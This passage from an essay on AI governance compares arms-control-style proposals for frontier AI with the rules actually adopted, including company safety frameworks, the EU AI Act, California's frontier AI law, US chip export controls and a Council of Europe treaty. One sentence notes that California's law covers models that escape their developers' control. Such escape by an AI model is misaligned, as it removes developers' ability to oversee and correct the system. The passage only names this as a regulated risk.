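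Poorer states would have little say in several of these designs. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would write rules for everyone and pressure states that refused. The main benefits for those that joined would be security and access to AI infrastructure. The NPT is unequal too, but it at least promises help with nuclear energy and eventual disarmament. Law and Ho point out that the IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology, and Belfield gives his proposed AI agency a similar mandate. Shaw and colleagues warn that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy and repeat old nuclear inequalities.

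Afina and Lewis also argued that fear of catastrophe was distracting people from harms that AI already causes, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. In 2023, however, officials were still concentrating on such harms. CyberScoop reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, thought discrimination was a more likely danger than extinction, and that Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, wanted to deal with present threats before long-term ones. The nuclear comparison attracted a lot of discussion, but it doesn't seem to have stopped governments from working on other problems.

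### What companies and governments adopted

The rules that now apply to frontier AI resemble arms control much less than the proposals do. The first were company safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels adapted from US biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must handle germs. The company wrote the rules for itself, and no rival government had to agree to them.

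The EU's AI Act grew out of European product safety law. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A compute threshold helps determine which developers have these duties. The Act's structure is closer to that of the drug regulator Afina and Lewis recommended than to that of the IAEA.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York has a similar law. The influence of weapons experts is easier to see here, because California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law also covers cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, so weapons specialists were not the only people who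 influenced it.

The Biden administration came closest to a nonproliferation regime with its AI Diffusion Rule, a unilateral export control that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of an international regime, that individual countries could then write those parts into law, and that an agency might eventually follow. Companies and some governments have done part of this, but the agency doesn't exist.

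States have nevertheless written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national defence.
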